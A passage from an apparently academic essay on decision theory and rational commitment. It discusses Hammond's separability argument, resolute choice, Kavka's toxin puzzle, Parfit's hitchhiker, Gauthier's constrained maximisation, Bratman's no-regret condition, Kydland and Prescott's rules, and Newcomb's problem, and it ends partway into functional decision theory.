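The economist Peter Hammond thinks that the agent should change her preferences instead. His 1988 argument has two main premises. The first is that how a problem is divided into stages should not affect what the agent ends up with. McClennen's chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (1990) quotes Hammond's statement that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. The second premise is that she chooses in the sophisticated way, following her current preferences at each point and predicting that she will do the same later. Given some technical assumptions, only expected utility maximisers can satisfy both. The sophisticated agent with Allais preferences violates the first, since she gets C if she must commit at the start and D if she may wait.

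Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret. He proves that an agent can avoid predictably regrettable consequences in every finite decision tree only if her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. Hammond borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had the Allais preferences himself until he noticed that they violated independence. A car costs $2,134.56, and a radio would add $93.85. The radio seems cheap next to the car, so the buyer is inclined to add it. Then he realises that he would never spend that much on a radio for a car he already owned. Savage concluded that his Allais preferences contained a similar error.

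The car buyer would probably agree that he had made a mistake, but a resolute gambler need not. As Thoma notes, an agent with Allais preferences still prefers C to D after the first draw, so she can look back on her gamble without regret. Machina argues that the earlier risk might still matter to her because a risk she has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", like a meal, and can affect what she wants next.

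Thoma argues that Hammond's premises depend on different views of the agent's ends, and that neither view supports both premises. If the agent's preferences among the prospects still open to her define her ends, taking the million serves them, and her earlier preference for another lottery does not matter. If her preferences among the original lotteries still define her ends, she should gamble, and the sophisticated choice is a mistake.

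A third view is that only outcomes count as ends, and that gambles are merely means to them. On this view, paying the fee is plainly irrational, because the agent gets the same winnings, less the fee, on every ticket. But Thoma argues that she can then avoid the fee by carrying out her plan, without giving up the Allais preferences. The third view has another advantage. If a desire for certainty could itself be an end, an agent might rationally prefer a certain million to a prospect that pays more than a million on every ticket, merely because the amount varies. (The agent with the 0.5 bonus would do so if the differences were small.)

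Other defenders of separability doubt that anyone can be resolute. Their objection, as McClennen states it in *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), is that people can make resolutions but will choose, when the time comes, as they would in a new problem, so those who try to be resolute will behave like myopic agents. If that is right, the resolute plan was never available, and the sophisticated agent loses nothing by ruling it out. The objection is too strong as a claim about human beings, since people do sometimes keep resolutions, such as diets.

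Steele and Stefánsson raise a conceptual version of the objection, asking what it could mean for an agent to choose against her preferences in order to complete a plan, if her preferences already take everything into account. If she cares about honouring commitments, a theorist should include that in the description of the outcomes. If she cannot depart from the plan, she has in effect bound herself and has no later choice to make. McClennen needs a third possibility, in which she is free to take the million, would take it in a new problem, and has a reason not to take it now. Whether this is possible depends largely on what "preference" means. She cannot choose against her preference if it is whatever guides her choice in the end, but she can if it is her ranking of the remaining prospects considered by themselves.

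Hammond's theorem therefore shows that the Allais preferences, separability, and indifference to how a problem is divided into stages cannot all be combined, but it does not show which of them to give up. In *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008), Rabinowicz reaches a similarly conditional conclusion about arguments from avoidable losses. They show which constraints an agent should satisfy if she wants to make her choices in a disunified way without risking such losses, but they don't prove that rationality itself requires those constraints.

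### Holton on reopening the question

The philosopher Richard Holton defends keeping resolutions without asking anyone to act against her present judgement. According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Holton holds that temptation often works by changing what people judge to be best. A smoker who has resolved to quit, for example, may come to think that one cigarette would do no harm. For Holton, a resolution consists of an intention to do something and a second intention not to let the first be deflected. Someone who keeps her resolution does not reconsider it, so she never forms the new judgement that reconsidering would have produced.

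Holton's agent doesn't compare the two options, so her experience differs from that of McClennen's agent, who compares them, sees that she would take the million in a new problem, and gambles anyway. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield 2010) develops Holton's idea by treating resolve as a separate rational capacity, alongside the capacities to judge what is best and to decide accordingly. It describes a diner who struggles to choose between several good dishes, orders salmon, and then sees other dishes arrive at nearby tables, each tempting him to reconsider. Changing the order would cause fuss, and even thinking about the alternatives would make him enjoy the salmon less, so he does better to stick to his decision.

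Critics ask why the second intention should survive when the first is in danger. *Reconsidering Resolutions* argues that temptation can undermine both equally. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that any extra reasons for the second intention may not help, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. Sun (2023) instead argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that making a resolution creates a new reason to act, much as making a promise does. If so, an agent can keep her resolution by weighing her reasons when she chooses, without needing a rule that overrides them.

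Holton's account fits dieters and diners better than it fits the gambler. Like the standard reply to collapse in ethics, his defence relies on human limitations. Reconsidering is risky for people because it takes effort and temptation distorts their judgement. The ideal agent of decision theory calculates without effort, and her preference for the certain million need not be a distortion, since she foresaw it accurately and may still endorse it afterwards. She therefore has no obvious reason to avoid reconsidering.

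### One plan or a general rule

Resolute choice shares the two-level structure of rule consequentialism. The agent selects a plan by its consequences and then judges her acts by whether they fit the plan. McClennen connects this with John Rawls's 1955 distinction between two kinds of rule, maxims and practices. A maxim, such as Smart's almanac, summarises what has usually worked, and people may make exceptions by appealing directly to the aims behind it. Under a practice, such as promising, people may not decide each case by appealing to the aims behind it, although they may still use those aims to criticise or reform the practice as a whole. McClennen thinks that a resolute agent's plan should constrain her as a practice does.

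McClennen also extends the argument to several people, an approach he compares to David Gauthier's. In one of his games, player A can end the game at once, with 3 for each player, or continue. If A continues, B can cooperate or protect herself. If B cooperates, A can choose 4 for each player, or 5 for A and 1 for B. If B protects herself, A's best reply leaves them with 2 each. If A obeys separability, A would take the 5, so B would protect herself. A foresees this and ends the game at once, with 3 each. If both players know that A is resolute, they can get 4 each. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen contrasts this with the standard view that people can coordinate only through enforcement, which uses up resources.

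But a plan is less general than a rule, because it applies only to the person who made it. Imagine two people who have both survived the first draw and must choose between the certain million and the gamble. One planned beforehand to gamble. The other has the same preferences and knew the odds, but never thought about what she would do. Under resolute choice, the first should gamble, but nothing follows for the second, because she has no plan to carry out. Under rule evaluation, if the best policy, judged before the draw, is to gamble, then both should gamble, whether or not they adopted that policy at the time.

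McClennen comes close to this position in a note that Piper quotes in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*. He leaves open whether an agent who never made a resolution might still treat as relevant what she would have resolved if she had considered the matter. Accepting that suggestion would bring resolute choice much closer to the evaluation of policies, but it would also raise a problem about timing. Whether an actual plan was the best one depends on the agent's beliefs and preferences when she made it. A hypothetical plan was never made, so we have to choose a date for it, and the choice matters because the agent would have resolved to gamble before the first draw but to take the million just after it.

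## The toxin puzzle and the hitchhiker: carrying out a plan that has already paid off

The gambler in the two-stage lottery got into difficulty because she valued certainty in a way expected utility theory does not allow. An agent who obeys that theory and whose preferences never change can face the same difficulty when other people respond to what they expect her to do. The doctor avoided it because her policy did not change how likely her patients were to test positive. In what MacIntosh (2022) calls strategic situations, other people predict an agent's choices from what they know about how she decides. She may then be able to gain only by committing herself to an act that will be against her interests when she performs it.

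### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, hours before she is due to drink, and she is free to change her mind and keep the money.

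Kavka does not put a price on the illness. If it is as bad for her as losing $10,000, the possible results are as follows:

| | Drinks the toxin | Does not drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to at midnight | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Did not intend to | −10,000 | 0 |

Drinking makes her 10,000 worse off in either row. By the afternoon she knows which row she is in and can't change it. If she judges each act by its own expected utility, she won't drink the toxin, and she can work this out before midnight.

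Kavka describes her attempts to get round the problem. She thinks of forming the intention and dropping it in the morning, but someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. She could make drinking the best act when the time comes by arranging to lose everything she owns to her least favourite political party, or to be killed by a hitman, if she fails to drink. But the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. She looks for evidence that earlier participants won only when they drank, and finds that nobody has received the offer before. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink.

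Kavka thinks that she will fail, or at least find it extremely hard, although she would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. He holds that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, not inner commands that she could issue at midnight. She has an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. People cannot believe something just because believing it would benefit them, since evidence constrains their beliefs, and reasons for acting constrain their intentions in the same way. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes a popular diagnosis along these lines, on which a reason for forming an intention must also be a reason for doing the intended act, and the million dollars is therefore the wrong kind of reason.

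A less reliable scanner would make little difference. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) models an agent who states her intention to a lie detector. He cites estimates that current lie detectors correctly classify true and false statements alike 70 to 80 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent, an agent who truthfully states that she intends to drink, and then drinks, can expect 750,000 − 10,000 = 740,000, while one who falsely claims the intention can expect 250,000. But the calculation does not help her form the intention, and Wapner concludes that the recommended course of action is useless to a rational player.

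Kavka's explanation assumes that the agent has no reason to drink once the money is in the bank. A rule theorist can deny this. If drinking is part of the best plan, and that is reason enough to drink, then the agent can expect to drink and so can intend to. Whether she can win the money therefore depends on whether act evaluation is correct, at least if she knows that she is rational.

### The ride home

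The puzzle also arises in more ordinary circumstances. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a motorist whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver there, a stranger, stops. The motorist has no money with her but offers a large reward, payable at her home, for a ride there. She cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away. She is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying": she never does what she believes will be worse for her. Once she is home, paying will be worse for her, so she knows that she would not pay. The stranger can tell, and leaves her in the desert for the night.

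Parfit argues that she cannot simply decide to pay, even though the decision would get her home, because she cannot decide to do what she knows she will not do. If she can make the decision, she must believe that she will stop being never self-denying.

Later writers call this case Parfit's hitchhiker and usually raise the stakes, so that the motorist will die if the stranger leaves her behind. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* sets the payment at $1,000 and suggests $1,000,000 as the value of her life. It also allows for a stranger who is only fairly good at reading faces. He might ask her whether she has thought through what she will do, and watch her expression as she answers.

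We can work out how good he needs to be. Suppose that he correctly identifies both payers and non-payers with probability *p*, and that he rescues only the people he takes for payers. If death has a utility of 0, the expected utilities are:

Payer: *p* × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 999,000*p*

Non-payer: (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000

These are equal when *p* = 1,000,000 ÷ 1,999,000, so payers do better once the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.03 per cent. If he guesses at random, non-payers do better by 500. At 51 per cent, payers can expect 509,490 and non-payers 490,000, and at 90 per cent, payers can expect 899,100 and non-payers 100,000. The threshold is low because the rescue is worth much more than the payment. If the ride only spared the hitchhiker an uncomfortable night, worth 2,000 to her, the driver would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

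Now suppose that he has brought her home and is waiting for his money. She will have 999,000 if she pays and 1,000,000 if she does not. Causal decision theory recommends keeping the money, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Evidential decision theory agrees, since she already knows that she is safe and paying would bring no further good news. (Functional decision theory recommends paying.)

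The proof from the medical test fails here because her policy affects the outcome in two ways. It determines whether she pays when she gets home, and it makes her chance of getting home *p* if she is a payer and 1 − *p* if she is not. Someone who evaluates the act of paying on arrival considers only the payment.

The two cases have the same structure, but our judgements about the hitchhiker are harder to interpret. She made a promise, and the driver will lose out if she breaks it, so people who think she should pay may be making a moral judgement. Drinking the toxin does nobody any good, so the toxin puzzle is the better test of whether someone has a reason to carry out a plan just because it was the best plan to have.

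### Gauthier's argument from dispositions

David Gauthier's test for ways of choosing was part of an attempt to show that keeping agreements is rational even for people who don't care about one another. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he considers agreements in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep it than if both break it. A straightforward maximiser breaks the agreement, while a constrained maximiser keeps it if she expects the other person to keep it too, and otherwise looks after her own interests.

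Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. If so, others will often refuse to make agreements with straightforward maximisers. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, explains that a constrained maximiser's disposition benefits her through the opportunities it brings, not through the choices she makes once she has them.

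So far this shows only that it is advantageous to be a constrained maximiser. Gauthier also claimed that the acts themselves are rational. *Preference's Progress* interprets his principle as saying that a choice is rational "if it expresses a disposition adoption of which maximizes". A person with the best disposition will sometimes keep an agreement to her own disadvantage, and this principle implies that she acts rationally in doing so. Darwall (2022) stresses that Gauthier held constrained maximisation to be the correct theory of rational conduct, not merely a theory that it would be useful to believe.

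Constrained maximisation is a closer parallel to rule consequentialism than resolute choice is, because it does not require the agent to have made a plan. A constrained maximiser who never thought about deserts before her car broke down should still pay the driver.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit agrees that the motorist would do better to be trustworthy, and that it is irrational for her not to make herself trustworthy if she can. But he denies that this makes it rational to pay. He adapts an idea from Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining to show that the inference is invalid.

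An armed robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open his safe. If the man refuses, the robber will start shooting his children. If the man opens it, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that they cannot help the police find him. In front of the robber, the man drinks a drug that makes him severely irrational for a short time. Soon he is begging the robber to kill the children because he loves them. Threats are now useless, so the robber's best option is to flee.

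It was rational for the man to take the drug, and it would be irrational for him to take an antidote while the robber was still there. But what he does under the drug's influence is not rational. Parfit concludes that we can have good reason to acquire and keep a motive even though acting on it is irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality".

Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber, and is therefore rational on any view. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) changes the example to meet this objection. The robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards has any further good effect. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This act results from the most advantageous disposition he could have, so Gauthier must count it as rational,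 which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

The example is a strong objection to the general principle, but it less clearly settles the hitchhiker case. Unlike the drugged man, who can no longer respond to reasons, the motorist can deliberate well when she reaches home and can see how her trustworthiness has served her aims. A defender of Gauthier could restrict the principle to dispositions that work through the agent's own reasoning. That would exclude the drug, but the restriction would still need its own justification.

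Parfit also objects to the claim that a theory is correct because believing it is beneficial. Suppose the standard self-interest theory recommends making ourselves believe Gauthier's theory. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support Gauthier's. Gauthier later stopped arguing from the standard theory, but Parfit thinks Gauthier still relied on the benefits of accepting his own theory. Parfit points out that if a demon rewarded people for believing that rational agents must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, the belief would benefit them but still be false.

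In practice the two philosophers give the motorist much the same advice, which is to become someone who pays, but they disagree about how to describe the payment. Parfit's position resembles Smart's view that the man who rescued Hitler did the wrong thing out of a disposition worth encouraging.

The disagreement could still affect what she can do. If she thinks paying would be irrational, and expects to be rational when she gets home, she cannot sincerely promise to pay. She may need a hypnotist, whereas someone who shares Gauthier's view can just decide to pay. Parfit replies that coming to believe Gauthier's view is no easier, since people can't adopt a belief just because it would be useful. A hypnotist who gave her the belief would also have to make her forget why she had wanted it.

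### Gauthier's later test

Advantageous dispositions can also become disastrous. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. The first tries to enslave the second by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second can stay free only by becoming disposed to ignore threats, and reasonably acquires that disposition. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If acts are rational whenever they express a disposition that was reasonable to acquire, the second person should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion but later gave it up.

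In Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the agent must check again when the time comes to act. The central example, adapted from David Hume, concerns two farmers. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better by harvesting together. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so I will gain nothing from helping you once my own crops are in. You know this, so we each harvest alone. To do better, I must be able to sincerely assure you that I will return your help, and I can do that only if I believe I will have sufficient reason to keep my word.

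Gauthier denies that all assurances are binding. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise if the friend will hardly mind. But an assurance can be binding even if it wasn't the best one I could have given. If I offer you $100 for something you would have sold for $50, I should still pay, provided that the object is worth $100 to me. If I paid only when my offer turned out to be the best I could have made, you would be foolish to deal with me.

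Gauthier therefore compares keeping the commitment with never having made one. If the agent expects to do at least as well by keeping it, she should choose the best act compatible with it. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is now best.

The test requires the motorist to pay, because she will have 999,000 after paying and would have had 0 if she had been unable to give an assurance. It also requires the agent in the toxin puzzle to drink. Gauthier points out that almost anyone would agree to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube that released the toxin into her mouth in the morning, if the billionaire allowed it. He argues that if it would be rational to put up with that for a million dollars, it must be rational simply to decide to drink and avoid the uncomfortable night. An opponent can reply that tying oneself down is an act with good effects, while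 drinking the toxin when one is free to refuse has only bad ones.

The test falls short of full rule evaluation, as Gauthier shows by adding chance to the harvest. Suppose harvesting alone is worth 5 to me and 9 to you. If we help each other, you get 10, and I get 8 with probability 0.8 or 0 with probability 0.2. If you help me but I don't help you, I get 10 and you get 0. I find out whether I have been lucky only after you have helped me.

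| | I help you | I do not help you | I never gave an assurance | Gauthier's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky (0.8) | 8 | 10 | 5 | Help |
| Unlucky (0.2) | 0 | 10 | 5 | Do not help |

In advance, a policy of helping you whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to me, which is better than 5. But if I am unlucky, then under the test I should break my word, since I would have been better off without the agreement. I can foresee this, so the most I can sincerely promise is to help you if I am lucky. That promise is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to you, and you prefer the 9 you get by working alone. We therefore miss an agreement that would have given each of us a higher expected utility.

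Gauthier once held that an agent should carry out any commitment that was reasonable when she made it, and he defended nuclear deterrence on that basis. He later rejected this view because an agent makes a threat expecting it to serve her interests, and when it fails she learns that it has not. If she carried it out anyway, she would be ignoring what she had learned. An assurance differs from a threat because the agent has usually learned nothing that counts against the agreement when her turn comes. If you help me because I promised to help you in return, I have gained what I hoped for.

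This test normally makes it irrational to carry out a failed threat, so a rational agent who knows this cannot sincerely make one. Gauthier softens the result by applying the test to general policies as well as to single commitments. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one competitor's price cut and still be better off than if it had never adopted a policy of retaliation. The same applies to the farmers if they expect ten such harvests. After bad luck in the first year, I can still expect 9 × 6.4 = 57.6 from keeping to the policy of unconditional help, compared with 50 from harvesting alone all ten years, so I should help you even in the bad year. But Gauthier excludes any policy that includes an "apocalyptic" threat, because no gain from the policy could outweigh the disaster of carrying out the threat.

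He admits that an agent who follows his test may miss opportunities, and he thinks every account of rational deliberation has some such defect. What looks best in advance may look worst later, and no way of choosing can guarantee the best results from both points of view.

Parfit's attack on a similar proposal shows how hard it is to give past benefits the right weight. Suppose the man on the island would have died long ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. His disposition has then benefited him overall, even if it kills him today. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would no longer lead to slavery. It would be absurd for him to die following a disposition just because it once saved his life.

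Parfit suggests that Gauthier should count an act as rational only if the disposition behind it is still benefiting the agent when she acts. This gives a sensible answer on the island, but it undermines the case for keeping agreements. The motorist's trustworthiness benefited her while the driver studied her face. Once she is home, she would do better to stop being trustworthy, if only for long enough to keep the money. Gauthier seems to need past benefits to count in the desert but not on the island, and his comparison with never having made a commitment does not clearly separate the two cases.

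### Regret and deliberation

The philosopher Michael Bratman also thinks intentions should have some stability, but he rejects Gauthier's conclusion about the toxin. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 2009) starts from the role of planning in human life. People settle on partial plans, fill them in later, and use them to coordinate with other people and to organize their own actions over time. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman finds resolute choice too restrictive because it prevents people from responding to a new ranking of their options. He also thinks sophisticated choice fails to explain why people should sometimes keep an intention even though they now rank another option higher.

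Bratman instead proposes a no-regret condition. Roughly, an agent has reason to keep to her plan, even if she now prefers to do something else, if once the plan is over she would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having abandoned it. Irene, who planned a diet and now wants cake, may well meet this condition, because by the end of the diet her hunger will have passed and, if she ate the cake, she will wish she had refused it.

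The agent in the toxin puzzle does not meet Bratman's condition. If she wins the money and doesn't drink the toxin, she will later be glad she didn't drink it. The motorist will also be glad to have kept her $1,000 if she cares only about her own safety and money. The condition therefore supports sticking to a plan in cases of temptation, where abandoning it has bad consequences later, but not carrying out a plan whose whole benefit has already arrived.

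*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) calls the standpoint from which the agent would feel regret "twice-future", because it belongs neither to the self who forms the intention nor to the self who acts on it. The article offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and argues that commitment depends on whether the agent can trust her earlier self. On either account, the agent's reason to persist depends on how she will later view the relation between her intention and her act, not just on whether the plan was best beforehand.

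Another defence of carrying out such plans evaluates deliberative procedures instead of acts. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) examines this argument as a way to avoid the difficulty that commitment seems redundant if the agent prefers the option she is committed to, and irrational if she prefers another. Some procedures allow an agent to choose an option she does not prefer. According to the argument, if such a procedure serves her better than one that always selects the preferred option, it is rational for her to use it and to do what it recommends.

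Gauthier (1994) argues this way, holding that a procedure's value includes the opportunities it creates as well as the acts it selects. A procedure that requires the motorist to honour good agreements is worth 999,000 to her if the driver is a perfect judge, while one that always selects the best remaining act is worth nothing. On this view, paying is rational because the better procedure recommends it.

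The doubtful step is the inference from a rational procedure to a rational act. Parfit can agree that it is rational to become someone who deliberates in this way and still hold that the deliberation sometimes leads to an irrational act. Gauthier sees no formal inconsistency in that position, but he objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, which his own account avoids. Whether this is a good reason to prefer his account depends on whether a theory of rationality should be judged by how well people do when they follow it.

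The motorist can at least pay against her preference without contradiction, because Andreou uses "preference" to mean a comparative evaluation of options, and a person's choice need not reveal that evaluation.

But Andreou also suggests that the contrast between evaluating acts and procedures may be too simple. What someone is doing at a given moment normally extends beyond that moment, and no one can act intentionally without accepting some constraints on their deliberation. Andreou prefers to distinguish between evaluating something as a whole and evaluating it through time. She argues that our verdicts on acts and procedures will not conflict as long as we evaluate both in the same way.

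In the hitchhiker case, we could treat making the agreement, taking the ride and paying as one extended act. That act is worth 999,000, and so is the procedure that produces it. If we instead evaluate from the moment of arrival, keeping the money is the better act, and a procedure that permits it is the better one to have from then on. Andreou's proposal explains why the two sides talk past each other, but it leaves open which kind of evaluation should guide the motorist when the driver asks for his money. A defender of act evaluation will say that only the part still to come is up to her.

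Like McClennen, Andreou thinks resoluteness, where possible, is better than binding oneself. She adds that suitable ways of binding oneself may be hard to find or obtain. For example, a chronic procrastinator may put off arranging the device that would stop her from procrastinating.

### Changing what the agent wants

An agent who judges every act by its own expected utility can also get the benefits of a trustworthy disposition if she wants the right things. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proposes this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of that theory. He discusses a blackmail case in which Stormy threatens to reveal something embarrassing that Donald has done. Revealing it would hurt them both, because she would be exposed as a blackmailer. Donald would lose less by paying than by refusing, and Stormy knows this, so she has reason to blackmail him. He would be better off if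 she knew that he would refuse.

Schwarz thinks that Donald would be insane to choose ruin over paying a blackmailer one dollar. Once the blackmail has happened, it is irrelevant that a person who refuses to pay would probably have escaped it. But someone building an agent could deter blackmailers by changing the agent's utilities. If Donald were so proud that he would rather be ruined, along with Stormy, than give in, refusing would be his best act, and she would have no reason to threaten him. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares what happens to others.

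The same change would save the hitchhiker. Suppose that she minds breaking a promise as much as losing $1,500. When she gets home, she would lose 1,000 by paying and 1,500 by not paying, so she pays. The driver can foresee this and gives her the ride. She ends up with 999,000, as a constrained maximiser would. Since she never breaks the promise, she loses nothing beyond the payment.

This is probably why most people pay their debts when nobody can make them. But it does not answer the original question of whether an agent without such feelings should pay. For this reason, McClennen refused to explain resoluteness by a taste for keeping to plans. If the motorist cares only about her own safety and money, Schwarz's proposal gives her a reason to acquire a conscience before she drives into the desert, but no reason to pay if she reaches home without one.

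Feelings are also less precise than policies. Someone who hates breaking promises may keep a foolish one, such as a promise to meet a friend when she should be preparing for an interview. Donald's pride would hurt him badly if Stormy misjudged him and made her threat anyway. Not everyone can acquire the feeling a situation requires. Kavka says the toxin would be no problem for people who took pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, but he stipulates that the person who receives the offer is not one of them.

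### Rules rather than discretion

Governments have a similar problem, and economists have mostly tried to solve it through institutions. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government that chooses the best policy at each point, given its current situation, can get worse results than one that follows a fixed rule. This can happen even if the government is well informed and wants what its citizens want, because citizens act on what they expect it to do.

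One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, but once people have built, the government will do better to pay for dams than to let the houses flood. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. They would not have built if they had been sure that the government would never pay.

Another of their examples is inflation. When prices rise faster than people expected, unemployment falls for a time, but inflation is harmful in itself. To see the problem in a simplified form, let *π* be the inflation rate that the central bank chooses and *e* the rate that people expected when they agreed their wages, both in per cent. Suppose that the bank wants to maximise

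4(*π* − *e*) − *π*²

If people expect no inflation, the bank scores 0 by creating none and 8 − 4 = 4 by creating 2 per cent. If they expect 2 per cent, it scores −8 by creating none and −4 by creating 2 per cent. Once wages are fixed, 2 per cent is the best choice whatever people expect. People who understand this expect 2 per cent, so the bank ends up with −4. A rule of zero inflation would have given the bank 0 if people had believed it would keep the rule.

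A central banker who was a constrained maximiser could announce zero inflation and keep to it, even though surprise inflation would be worth 4. Kydland and Prescott proposed making the rules hard to change except in an emergency, rather than relying on finding such people. They suggested that Congress could pass economic policy laws that took effect only after two years.

The delay makes a change inconvenient and also removes the gain from it. If Congress votes today for 2 per cent inflation in two years' time, people can take it into account when they next agree their wages. The inflation then surprises nobody, and Congress can expect −4 from the change instead of 4. Legislators who judge the vote only by its own consequences therefore have no reason to abandon the rule. The government chooses the rule for its overall results, as a rule theorist would, but nobody has to reject the act that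 looks best at the time.

Courts can do the same for private agreements. If the motorist could sign a contract in the desert, and a court would fine her more than $1,000 for breaking it, paying would be her best act when she got home. But such an arrangement has to be in place before the other person decides how to respond. The motorist may have no way to make one at the roadside, and Kavka's billionaire forbids it.

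## Newcomb's boxes and the Bomb case: a policy that was predicted before the choice

A plan, like a contract, can come too late to influence other people. The hitchhiker can decide to pay while the driver is still studying her face, but in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the other party may have responded before the agent has heard of the problem. In that case the agent has no earlier plan or assurance to keep, so any rule that guides her must be one she never adopted.

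### A million dollars in a closed box

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. She may take both boxes or only box B. Some time ago, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in box B if he expected her to leave box A behind, and nothing if he expected her to take both. He has since left, and nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes. If we treat dollars as units of utility, the possible results are:

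| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An agent who follows EDT asks how good it would be to learn that she had performed each act. If she takes only box B, the predictor probably foresaw this and filled it. If she takes both, he probably left it empty:

Only box B: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

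So she takes one box. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher value under EDT as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

An agent who follows CDT notices that her act has no effect on box B. Let *q* be her probability that it is full. Taking only box B is worth 1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever *q* is. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, because one act is better than the other in every possible state. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning and leave box B empty, so she usually gets only $1,000.

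Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance depends on what one holds fixed. The causal argument varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, although the two almost always match. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator gives 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If we hold fixed the match between prediction and act, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. Dominance can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which facts should stay fixed when the act varies.

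In this version, the agent sees the same thing whatever the predictor has done, so a policy consists of a single act. The best policy is to take one box, and EDT also recommends this. But EDT departs from the best policy once the agent can see into box B, so the match here doesn't show that EDT is a form of rule evaluation.

### Two transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if and only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both are full. A policy must now cover two observations. If the predictor is still right 99 per cent of the time, the four possible policies have these values:

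| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | 990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | 10,010 |

The best policy gives up $1,000 whenever box B is full. But an agent who can see the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. CDT recommends taking both, as before, and EDT now does too. In the opaque version, taking one box was evidence that box B was full. Here the agent already knows that it is full, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and taking both means another $1,000. The predictor can foresee this, so followers of either theory usually find box B empty.

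The doctor was willing to give up some utility for a test result, but an EDT agent would pay to avoid seeing into box B. Before the predictor made his prediction, she would pay up to 979,000 for an opaque cover, because she could expect 990,000 with it and 11,000 without it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious defect, because an agent who gains by ignoring information ought to be able to ignore it without a cover. They also point out that the case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, though many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suggest that the moral overtones of the desert case explain the difference.

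In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a class of undergraduates in which few of those who favoured one box used EDT's reasoning. Their argument was that committing oneself to one box makes it likely that the predictor will supply the million, and many of them came to agree that this also supported taking one box when both were transparent. Nobody disputes the argument as advice for someone who can bind herself before the prediction, but it is hard to explain why it should guide someone who could not.

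### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to recommend taking one box in both versions. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, and programs are much easier to copy and predict than people. Under FDT, the agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. A predictor who simulates her accurately evaluates the same function, just as two calculators can do the same sum. She asks which output would have the best results, counting its results wherever anyone evaluates the function.

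The three theories differ only in how they assign probabilities to outcomes. Let *w* stand for an outcome, *a* for an act, *o* for what the agent has observed, and *F* for her decision function. Each theory ranks acts by one of these sums over the possible outcomes:

EDT: Σ P(w | a, o) × u(w)

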